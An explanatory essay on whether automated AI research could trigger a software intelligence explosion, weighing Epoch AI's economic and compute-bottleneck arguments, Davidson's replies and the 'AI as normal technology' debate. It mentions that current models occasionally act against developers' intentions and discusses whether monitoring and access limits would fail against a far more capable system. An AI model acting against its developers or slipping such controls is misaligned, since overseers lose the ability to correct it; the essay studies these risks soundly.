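# Epoch AI and "AI as Normal Technology" on whether automated AI research is dangerous

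## The feared feedback loop, and Epoch's claim that AI's value lies outside research

Automated AI R&D means AI systems doing some or all of the work of AI researchers and engineers. That work includes writing training code, running experiments, reading the results and deciding what to try next.

The fear is that automated AI research could create a feedback loop. Suppose a company has AI systems that can do much of this research, and uses them to improve its software, meaning the algorithms and data behind its models. They find a method that needs half the computing power for the same performance. The company can then run twice as many AI researchers on the chips it already owns, or use the freed computing power to train a more capable model. Either way, a stronger research force works on the next improvement. If each improvement arrives sooner than the last, AI software improves faster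 and faster on a roughly fixed stock of chips. Forecasters call this a software intelligence explosion. The end point is an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help. *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 essay from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls this recursive self-improvement.

Most of the danger comes from the speed. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reports in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* that some economic models predict many years of progress at the current rate would fit into months. Rodriguez adds in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that each round leaves less time to check a new model before it starts helping build the next. Today's AI models occasionally act against their developers' intentions, and Anthropic warns that such faults could compound from one generation to the next until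 people lose control. For these reasons, several developers have written thresholds for automated AI R&D into their safety policies.

Two groups of doubters think this picture is wrong or overdrawn. Epoch AI is a nonprofit, founded in 2022, that studies what drives AI progress. Several of its researchers stress that computing power limits this progress and that automating ordinary work is more valuable than automating research. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who developed their view of AI as a "normal technology" at Princeton University, hold that AI's effects depend on its deployment, which is slow. They expect change over decades, while some Epoch authors expect explosive economic growth. Essays in Epoch's newsletter present only the views of the people who sign them.

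### What research has contributed to growth

In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Epoch AI researchers Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett disagree on economic grounds with the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who had all singled out scientific research as AI's most important benefit. Erdil and Barnett concede that a technology able to automate all R&D, and used for nothing else, would probably add at least a few percentage points to yearly economic growth, but they deny that automating R&D would be its most valuable use.

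Erdil and Barnett's evidence is growth accounting for the United States from 1988 to 2022. Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, grew by about 1.9% a year. Roughly half of that came from capital deepening, meaning workers had more and better equipment. Total factor productivity, the growth not explained by measured inputs, supplied about 0.8 points. The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes only 0.2 of those points to R&D financed by private firms. Public R&D has a smaller budget but larger spillovers, and Erdil and Barnett use Fieldhouse and Mertens's (2023) estimate that it produced about a quarter of total factor productivity growth, or another 0.2 points. Together, private and public R&D account for 0.4 of the 1.9 points, or about 20%. Better management, learning on the job and the spread of known techniques explain much of the rest.

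They check the result against spending. The United States invests about $5 trillion a year in capital and $1 trillion in private R&D, and capital's share of productivity growth (50%) is likewise about five times that of private R&D (10%).

Erdil and Barnett argue that automating labour in general would be more valuable than automating R&D. They compare output elasticities, the percentage by which output rises when an input rises by 1%. The elasticity of labour in the United States is about 0.6, which they put at around five times that of R&D, implying about 0.12 for R&D. On those numbers, doubling the labour supply with everything else fixed would raise output by about half, and doubling R&D would raise it by about 9%. The country also spends some 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, and their rule of thumb is to automate whatever earns the most pay. To address the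 objection that official data miss much of what research does, they borrow the parameters of Bloom and colleagues (2020), who assume that research drives all growth in total factor productivity. Even then, the elasticity of R&D reaches only about 0.3, half that of labour.

I think this settles less than it seems to, because total value and marginal value come apart.

 

If research labour has a fifth of the elasticity of ordinary labour but receives a twentieth of the spending, an extra dollar spent on it adds about four times as much output. This estimate is rough, because the R&D elasticity also covers laboratories and equipment, and the gains from research come late. On the essay's own numbers, a society with only a few AI workers would do best to put them into research, even though most of the total value would come from ordinary work once AI workers became plentiful. The 20% figure is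 also an average over decades in which research effort grew slowly, so it is a poor guide to a year in which that effort grew tenfold.

Erdil and Barnett's partial answer is that most of the benefit of research goes to other firms, so a company has weak reasons to use its AI systems for research. That is plausible for research in general, but less so for an AI developer, which can keep an algorithmic improvement secret and build it into its next product.

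### Which jobs would go first

Erdil and Barnett next argue that by the time AI can do all of a researcher's job, it will already have taken over a large share of more routine jobs. Many people expect AI to automate science early because science looks like abstract reasoning, at which current models are strong. Erdil and Barnett reply that research requires far more than that. They took the 14 tasks that O*NET, an American occupational database, lists for medical scientists, and guessed which ones a system with purely linguistic, logical and mathematical abilities could do. They guessed that it could do only 6, including writing articles and applying for grants, and only one of the five most important, standardising drug dosages and manufacturing procedures. They then had GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, sort the tasks of 12 research occupations by whether they need reasoning alone, complex computer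 use or physical presence, and the results were similar.

The count for medical scientists is a poor guide to AI research, because several of the tasks that failed involve toxic materials, tissue samples or laboratory instruments, which AI researchers don't handle. AI research does require the other abilities on the essay's list, which are operating software, working with colleagues, and keeping a complex project on course for weeks, but these have improved quickly. Anthropic cites METR's measurements of the software tasks that models can complete about half the time. In March 2024 Claude Opus 3 managed tasks that take a person four minutes, and two years later Claude Opus 4.6 managed tasks that take a person 12 hours.

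Even so, a weaker version of the claim holds. A system that could do everything an AI researcher does could probably do most other computer work too, but companies would decide separately where to use it first.

Erdil and Barnett, who also expect a shortage of computing power to stall any software-only loop, conclude from the two steps that AI's takeoff will be "diffuse and salient". It will be diffuse because automation will spread across a large part of the economy, and salient because most people will see it, for instance through large-scale job losses. They expect several disruptive waves of automation, over years or decades, before any explosive growth or medical revolution, and they expect public opinion to shift long before the process ends. They still think growth could eventually be ten or more times faster than today. The forecast matters for safety because it implies that society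 would get a long and very visible warning.

Both men soon had a financial stake in the thesis. In April 2025, *Announcing Mechanize, Inc* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) introduced a company that builds simulated workplaces, tests and training data with the aim of automating the whole economy. The announcement repeats the essay's prediction that AI will create more value through ordinary labour than through "geniuses in a data center", and it measures the market by the world's wages, around $60 trillion a year. The company's first target was software development, the ordinary job closest to AI research, according to The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*. *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) confirms the move from Epoch and reports the anger it caused, including doubts about Epoch's integrity. The founders gain if AI developers believe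 that training models for office work pays better than training them for science, which is close to the business advice the essay gives. They also gain if the public expects full automation to arrive gradually. These interests are a reason to check their guesses, such as the task labels, more carefully than their published statistics. They don't refute the argument, and the founders may well have started the company because they believed it.

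### The critics, and the difference between value and danger

One sympathetic critic accepted much of the economics but still expected AI research to be automated early. The critic argued that AI researchers earn such high salaries that they are worth replacing even while AI workers remain expensive to run. Research rewards raw cognitive ability more steeply than most jobs do. It also tolerates error, because a hundred bad ideas do little harm if one is brilliant, whereas a surgeon has to be reliable every time. It is barely regulated. AI companies also know the work firsthand and have years of their own code and experiments to train on. The O*NET exercise does not address these arguments about incentives and how well the work suits AI.

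The same critic argued that even if broad automation adds more to national income, automated research in AI, chip design, cyber operations and weapons could add more to national power, and rival governments may care about power first. Another reader objected that the essay treats a job as either automated or not, and so overlooks what people and AI systems can do together. Erdil and Barnett had argued that coding tools had not yet dramatically sped up research. The reader thought this was weak evidence because the tools had only just become good.

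Barnett answered some of his readers by narrowing the thesis. He said he expects AI to match or surpass people across essentially all tasks in the long run. His claim about elasticities was that automating R&D alone would raise output much less than automating labour broadly. He still considered technological progress important, but said it depends on infrastructure, tools and supporting labour outside the laboratory. This is a fair defence of the economics, but it doesn't answer the strategic objection or address which job companies will automate first.

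Epoch's claim that AI's value lies outside research also does little to settle whether automated AI research is dangerous. Even if AI research never supplies more than a sliver of AI's economic value, the risk would not be proportionally small. Work on dangerous pathogens makes up a tiny share of national income, and nobody infers from this that it is safe. The danger of the feared loop depends on whether AI systems become much more capable faster than people can test and control them, and a few thousand researchers at a few companies largely determine how fast capabilities improve. A software intelligence explosion could still happen even if every figure in the growth accounting were right. The part of the essay that would be reassuring, if true, is its prediction that the disruption of ordinary work will come first.

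### The order of automation in late 2026

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on its own work. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Alphabet reports that AI wrote 50% of new code at Google in 2026. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure only quantity. Thomas Kwa of METR argued that, under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold rise still implies that coding agents alone more than double what an individual researcher gets done.

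Writing code is easier to automate than research itself. Anthropic describes a research experiment in which Claude agents worked on the open safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

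AI models' research judgement lags behind. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked its models for a better next step. A Claude judge preferred the best model's suggestion in 64% of them. At 127 other moments, where the researcher's choice had been strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. In September the company said Claude "leads" 26% of its AI R&D (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). People remain a constraint on the rest because agents at Anthropic spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to a company study described in Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*.

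All of these are a company's statements about itself, made in the year of its stock-market flotation. The one outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing employees. They found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) explains why these figures are uncertain. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models.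 Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* that this makes METR's work harder to check.

Ordinary firms use AI much less. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, charted the Census Bureau's fortnightly business survey up to October 2026. Among firms with 250 or more employees, 40.7% had used AI in some business function in the previous two weeks, up from around 30% in February. Among firms with five to nine employees, the figure was 21.1%. (The Bureau broadened its question in November 2025, so earlier figures, about 12% for large firms, are not comparable.) Use is also light. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in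 *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. While 69% of firms use AI, the executives use it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years.

The 80% and 41% figures measure different things, so their ratio doesn't show who is ahead. The first is a share of lines of code inside one company that makes the tool. The second is a share of firms, and a firm counts in full even if one employee only asked a chatbot for help with a letter. Anthropic's 26% depends on the company's own view of what counts as leading a piece of work. A proper comparison would need the share of tasks or working hours that AI has taken over in each place, and nobody has published that for both. The closest available comparison is reported productivity.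 In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 research staff polled by Anthropic was that their output was about four times what it would be without AI, a figure the company thinks is somewhat too high. Most executives elsewhere saw no change. Staff were estimating their own output while executives were judging a whole firm, but the gap is too wide for that difference to explain all of it.

Erdil and Barnett's prediction has not strictly failed, because it was about what would happen before AI takes over research completely, and people at Anthropic still choose the problems and judge the results. But AI research is already much more automated than most other work. If METR is right, this partial automation has already sped up AI progress at one leading developer, without the waves of job losses that Erdil and Barnett expected to come first.

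## Whether limited computing power would stop the loop

AI research is turning out to be easier to automate than most other work, so Erdil and Barnett's case against a software intelligence explosion depends heavily on their other argument, about computing power. Researchers find out what works by running experiments, and experiments need chips. If a company suddenly had a million AI researchers but no new chips, most of the researchers might have to wait for results.

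### Returns to research

Even with plenty of chips, the loop could die out because ideas get harder to find. Economists describe this with a number r, the returns to research. Doubling all the research effort ever spent on a technology multiplies its efficiency by 2 to the power r.

Suppose AI systems do all the research, so that doubling software efficiency also doubles the research workforce. The loop then speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. At r = 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the one before, but there are twice as many researchers to do it, so doublings arrive at a steady rate. At r = 2, each doubling takes only 1.4 times as much research as the last, so it arrives in about 70% of the time. At r = 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much research as the last, so the wait doubles.

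Estimates for AI software fall on both sides of 1, with wide margins of error. In their Epoch AI essay, Erdil and Barnett accept that an explosion would be about as likely as not if researchers' effort were the only input, but they object that research also needs experiments.

### A ceiling on the pace

How much this matters depends on how easily extra researchers can replace missing compute. Economists often use this formula:

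Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute and L is research labour, all set to 1 today. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ). If it is below 1, then with compute fixed, the pace has a limit that it cannot exceed however much labour is added. The table shows the pace, as a multiple of today's, calculated from the formula for different amounts of labour with K held at 1.

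| Elasticity | ρ | 100 times the labour | 1 million times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.43 | 3.7 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 7.7 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 1,000 | none |

Erdil and Barnett use an elasticity of substitution of 0.7, which Oberfield and Raval (2014) estimated for labour and capital in American manufacturing. They offer it as an example of how strongly inputs depend on each other elsewhere in the economy, but say they know of no good estimate for AI research. They also point to the modest effect of coding tools so far, and to the fact that AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress of the software fields they compared. They call this evidence low-quality and conclude that an explosion is unlikely but possible.

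They write that at an elasticity of 0.7, the loop would fizzle out before software became ten times as efficient. This is a claim about the total gain, whereas the table's ceiling limits only the pace. Research at five times today's pace wouldn't last long enough to add up to an enormous total, because ideas would keep getting harder to find while research effort could no longer grow.

Erdil and Barnett don't show how they reached their figure, but a simple calculation gives something close. If r is 1 and the pace jumps at once to five times today's, it then falls as efficiency rises and returns to today's level once software is five times as efficient. If software now improves threefold a year, the fivefold gain takes about nine months. With a ceiling of 32, the same calculation gives a 32-fold gain.

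### Davidson's reply

Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research nonprofit, gives the fullest reply in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He thinks studies of other industries are weak evidence about AI research. They typically cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two, while the loop would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also mostly measure the short run, before firms have reorganised around a new mix of inputs. Over the long run, an elasticity of 1 describes economic growth well, and fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise a laboratory in weeks.

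The studies also measure the number of workers but not their skill. In a survey, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one, and the median answer was six times. That is more than the fivefold maximum that an elasticity of 0.7 implies for even an unlimited number of workers.

Davidson's most important argument is that research needs experiments, and better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. Research labour and experiments then grow together. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative, and these don't need less computing power over time because the largest runs keep growing. Davidson replies that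 the world can run fewer such experiments than it could ten years ago, yet software progress has not slowed. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since each leading company may have kept up its own number of large experiments by spending more.

Another critic argued that if compute were a hard bottleneck, the effects would already be visible. In the 13 years after AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the deep learning boom, the compute available for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude, while research labour grew by three or four. If the elasticity were well below 1, companies would have ended up with far more compute than their researchers could use and spent a shrinking share of their budgets on it, which did not happen. Davidson found this argument compelling against the simple formula, but less so against a version that counts only near-frontier experiments,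 because the ratio of those experiments to researchers has changed much less.

Davidson concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0. In that range, limited compute would slow the early stages of an explosion only a little but could stop the later ones. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective compute, meaning training compute multiplied by software efficiency, will at some point grow 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware. His range for ρ is based largely on his view that a ceiling below 10 is implausible and one below 30 is doubtful. He formed that view by talking to AI researchers and thinking through what abundant labour could do, so it is an informed guess about the quantity in dispute.

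### What the laboratories' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity in AI research itself. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, covering 27 company-years, to see how each laboratory's mix of compute and staff changed with the relative price of the two. With raw compute as the input, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which implies that limited compute puts no ceiling on progress. When they replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, the estimate fell to −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

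Both results come from the same trend, in which laboratories spent a growing share of their research money on compute. A unit of compute became much cheaper relative to wages, so it looks as if laboratories were replacing people with compute. But a near-frontier experiment became more expensive, because frontier models grew so quickly. When the price is measured per experiment, the trend suggests that laboratories paid more because their staff could not do without the experiments.

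The data can't show which reading is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio a news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, and they acknowledge that it could badly distort the second estimate. The first estimate is also fragile, since it dropped from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold for a ceiling, when they calculated compute prices differently.

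### A calculation for language models

Anson Ho of Epoch AI and Whitfill took another approach and estimated r from OpenAI's growth since late 2022. They express growth in natural logarithms, so that 1.1 means roughly tripling every year. Software efficiency grew at 1.1, compute at 1.3 and staff at 0.85. They give compute a weight of 0.67 in research effort, based on its share of OpenAI's research spending, which leaves 0.33 for labour. Returns are the growth of efficiency divided by the growth of inputs:

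r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

That figure is almost exactly at the threshold. But if compute stays fixed, only the labour part of research effort can grow, and the effective figure falls to a third of this, about 0.32. The loop then clearly fizzles out, even though the calculation assumes an elasticity of 1, which favours the loop more than 0.7 would.

The result depends on how fast software improves, and Ho has since raised his estimate. In a 2026 Epoch AI essay, he estimates that software improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3, which raises the two figures to about 2.0 and 0.67 (this report's calculation). A loop on fixed compute would still fizzle out unless software improved about 31-fold a year, which is within Ho's interval but towards the top.

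The two-thirds cut to r depends on Davidson's argument that experiments need less computing power as software improves. If better software multiplies useful experiments as well as researchers, there is no reason to make the cut, and r stays near 2.0 on Ho's newer estimate. If only near-frontier experiments are useful, the cut applies.

The weight of 0.67 on compute also suggests that Davidson's ceilings are too high, because he gave compute and labour equal weight. Recalculating with compute at two-thirds lowers the ceiling from 5 to about 2.6 at an elasticity of 0.7, and from 32 to about 7.6 at ρ = −0.2.

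### Gains that appear only in larger training runs

Another problem, according to Ho's essay, is that some new ideas help only when companies train larger models, though researchers usually treat software progress as the result of the ideas themselves.

His main example comes from experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who compared the LSTM, an older type of neural network for text, with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. In training runs of 10^15 arithmetic operations, the Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM for the same performance, and at 3 × 10^16 operations it needed 26 times less. Extending the trend to 10^23 operations and including later improvements gives a total gain of more than 20,000 times. Most of this comes from two changes, the Transformer itself and a better balance between model size and training data. Much of what looks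 like a steady stream of discoveries could therefore be the effect of a few old ones that save more compute as training runs grow. That effect would stop increasing if training runs stopped growing.

The evidence is suggestive at best. The experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, so the largest figure is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. Models also improved over the year before Ho wrote without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data is the easier explanation. If he is right, AI systems might keep improving software by using the chips they already have to build better training data. Ho concluded that a software intelligence explosion was less likely than he had thought, but he did not rule it out.

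Forethought concedes in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) that r would halve if software progress were half as fast with training compute held constant, and that this "could very plausibly block" an explosion. On Ho's faster estimate, halving lowers r from 2.0 to 1.0, exactly the dividing line.

If a fixed supply of chips stalled progress, the stall might not be permanent, because AI could help pay for and produce more chips. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which higher output finances further research. In one simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors produces explosive growth within six years. They find that this result holds despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. This process would be slower and more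 visible than an explosion inside one company's data centres, and closer to what Erdil and Barnett expect.

### How many researchers can work at once

Trammell (2026), Epoch AI's head of economics, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that it is implausible to assume, as standard growth models do, that a company with enough researchers can make progress as fast as it likes. Trammell points out that two teams that write the same paper produce only one paper's worth of knowledge. Some steps also have to wait for others. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but the computations within each training run still happen in sequence.

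Trammell therefore adds what he calls parallelization technology, the tools that let researchers divide work, coordinate and combine their results. Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents is an example. At any moment, either the supply of researchers or the ability to use them together sets the limit. There are three possible outcomes once AI does the research:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the effective supply of researchers, the usual models are right.
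- If it improves more slowly than that supply but faster than the technology under study, an explosion still happens, only later.
- If it improves just fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Trammell still thinks that automated research will probably produce a technological explosion. AI researchers can share code, logs and context far more easily than people can, so switching from human to AI researchers could cause a large one-off increase in how many can work together. AI researchers could also become more intelligent, which his limit on the number of researchers doesn't account for. He claims that past growth rates alone cannot show whether or when an explosion would come.

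### Experiments that could settle it

Nearly every number in this debate comes from indirect evidence, and several Epoch authors want experiments instead. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much they discover. They would also test how often methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones, and how much software progress comes from better data. Trammell suggests giving ever larger groups of AI agents a fixed period to make NanoGPT, a small open-source language model, cheaper to train. The point at which extra agents mostly duplicate each other's work would show how well research can run in parallel.

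Ho and Whitfill warn that only a few organisations can afford tests at the largest scale. These organisations are the AI developers, and only they know how their research compute and staff have changed over time.

### Data, and the strength of the loop today

A shortage of data is another possible obstacle, but Forethought argues in a 2026 essay that it would slow an explosion without stopping it. Better software needs less data for the same result, so the loop doesn't depend on ever larger datasets. Improving the quality of the data is harder. Companies now do this with human experts and human-made software, but AI systems that surpass people will have to create better examples from scratch. These systems would also invent methods that no human has written about, so there would be few examples to learn from, and current models learn poorly from a handful of examples. Forethought expects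 these handicaps to slow every step by a similar proportion, so each step could still be faster than the last. It would be surprised if they more than doubled the length of an explosion. The argument fails if the handicap grows with each generation, for instance because checking superhuman work keeps getting harder.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate the loop's current strength by multiplying three quantities: the returns to research, the extra research effort that a more capable model provides, and the extra capability that more efficient software provides. If the product is above 1, progress speeds up without more people or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They set the returns to research at 1, and a regression on past models suggests that multiplying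 software efficiency by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to the index, so the loop sustains itself only if each point adds more than about 15% to research effort.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual productivity gain at 9% per point. They get this by spreading the fourfold gain that Anthropic staff report over the 16 points that separate Claude Opus 4.8 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when coding tools had no clear benefit. Meeting the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain. They think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and the effect on total research effort is smaller still because labour is only one part of that effort.

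However, the conclusion depends heavily on its inputs, including the assumption that software efficiency triples each year. If efficiency instead grows tenfold, as Ho estimates, and nothing else changes, the threshold works out to about 7%, low enough that the loop would already sustain itself at 9% per point. If AI has only doubled productivity, each point adds about 4%, which is too little to sustain the loop at either rate of efficiency growth. The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI became much more useful to researchers, so the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones did.

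Crossing the threshold would not guarantee a lasting explosion either. AI systems might speed up only the parts of research with quick, clear tests, such as making code run faster, until the remaining parts limited overall progress. In a note METR (2026) published in July, Cunningham and Whitfill called the calibration "very loose". They found none of the evidence for such bottlenecks overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

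## AI as normal technology, and a test of AI agents as researchers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI would change the world slowly even if AI research became enormously faster. Their argument doesn't depend on a shortage of chips. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published the essay in April 2025.

Major technologies such as electricity and the internet count as "normal", and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform cognitive work much as earlier machines transformed physical work. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. They think the history of earlier technologies is a better guide, so they expect change over decades. Narayanan gave the same timescale in a 2026 Persuasion interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*.

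### From a new method to everyday use

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages that people often conflate. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns methods into products and applications. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process by which use spreads, often through changes to organisations, customs and laws. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can happen, and a better method doesn't remove the limits on later stages.

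Applications take a long time to develop when mistakes can have serious consequences. DeepMind's AlphaZero played chess against itself and became better than any human within hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars could handle more realistic conditions and so collect better data. That loop took more than two decades because safety concerns limited how far developers could expand each round of testing. Organisations also rely on a lot of unwritten knowledge, which developers may have to learn separately in each industry or even each firm.

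Adoption is slow for similar reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to help make decisions about them, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of these still rely on simple statistical methods that are decades old. Complex models can fail in ways that testing misses. A sepsis prediction tool made by Epic, a medical software company, looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing the tool partly relied on the doctor's diagnosis.

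Electrification is the main example of slow diffusion in "AI as Normal Technology". For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned whole factories around production lines, which also meant hiring and training workers differently. Narayanan and Kapoor see early signs of the same pattern in generative AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used it, but only for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

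### Why they think faster research would change little

Narayanan and Kapoor say this argument applies "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up", which is their most important claim for automated AI research. They think AI's benefits and risks both arise mainly from deployment. An AI system has to prove reliable in less important decisions before an organisation trusts it with important ones, and they expect a system that follows instructions in a dangerously literal way to fail those earlier trials.

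Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI methods will improve as fast as the volume of research suggests. The number of AI papers doubles in less than two years, but the field has often crowded around popular ideas. It sidelined neural networks for decades, and the Transformer has dominated for most of the last ten years. They cite a study of more than a billion citations, which found that it is harder for new ideas to break through in fields that publish more.

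"AI as Normal Technology" says little about AI systems doing AI research. It allows that recursive self-improvement might speed up the development of AI methods without limit. But it says a gradual increase in automation is more likely than a single moment at which self-improvement begins, because AI development already relies heavily on AI.

In discussing superintelligence, "AI as Normal Technology" mentions runaway self-improvement only as a common fear and doesn't examine how automated research would work. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that what matters is power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, and that people gain power by using tools. They therefore argue that AI should be compared with people who have AI to help them. They expect AI to far outperform such people at only a few real-world tasks. For example, they predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained teams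 at forecasting elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right, people can keep control with fairly ordinary engineering, such as audits, monitoring, automatic shutdowns and strict limits on what each system can access.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explained why they had written so little about self-improvement in the essay. They don't expect self-improvement to produce superintelligence, because a better technical design can't remove the external obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems. They also think the field is nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, and they had found more unsolved research problems than they expected. But in a footnote they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement is achieved. This concession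 is hard to reconcile with the claim that the thesis holds at any speed of research.

### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research leads to superintelligence within a few years. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, he objects that they look at the most cautious users of AI, when the most aggressive ones will determine how fast it spreads. A hospital may take years to approve a sepsis predictor, but Alexander cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without involving their institutions.

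Narayanan and Kapoor's guide cites a much lower figure from an American Medical Association survey, in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. They note that much AI use in high-risk professions is mundane, such as transcribing notes. The gap between the two figures for doctors shows how much the dispute over diffusion depends on what counts as use.

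Alexander also thinks self-driving cars are weaker evidence than they seem. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so he attributes the two decades to how inefficiently current AI learns from data, and future systems may learn more efficiently. This is a good objection to the claim about developing applications, but a weaker one to the claim about adoption, since regulators and customers would still need time to trust a car that had learned quickly.

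He explains superintelligence by comparing intelligence with size. People could argue over whether a long, thin snake is larger than a human, but a jumbo jet clearly is, and a system could be just as clearly more intelligent than any person. He sees no reason for the best possible forecasting to be near today's human level, which has risen several times since the 1980s. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they expect human ability to keep rising too, because people will use better tools. They argued that more computation gives little advantage in forecasting, unlike in chess.

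The disagreement over control follows from this one. Alexander thinks monitoring and access limits are useful while AI systems are near human ability but would fail against a far more capable adversary. He notes that intelligence agencies protect their computers but also have to make sure their own officers aren't working for the enemy. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will make deception possible but also help detect it, and they don't consider control without alignment particularly hard.

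### Whether slow diffusion can bind a laboratory

Alexander's strongest objection is that an intelligence explosion at first requires only AI companies to adopt AI, not hospitals or factories. AI companies face few of the barriers in Narayanan and Kapoor's account. They can use a new model internally before turning it into a product, and their employees are experts. The light regulation, tolerance of error and ready training data that Erdil and Barnett's critic pointed to also make adoption easier. Anthropic handed most of its coding to Claude in little more than a year, whereas factories took decades to benefit from electricity.

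Reorganisation is the one barrier that clearly remains. Agents at Anthropic spend most of their time waiting for people, which suggests that the company, like the early electrified factories, has not yet arranged its work around the new technology. But a company with a strong incentive can reorganise much faster than an economy.

Commenting on Anthropic's chart of how much of its research Claude leads, Narayanan argued that delegating tasks to AI is not the same as automating a whole process, and that neither guarantees faster progress. Many software teams now have AI write almost all of their code, but they still need people, and it is unclear how much their users have gained. He expects people to keep doing the work that connects one well-defined task to the next, even after AI can do all the tasks. He also warned that if researchers rely on similar models, each may produce more, but their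 ideas may become more alike and the field may advance more slowly.

These limits on research are plausible. Slow diffusion, by contrast, can delay a much more capable model's impact on the wider economy, but it has little effect on how quickly a company builds that model.

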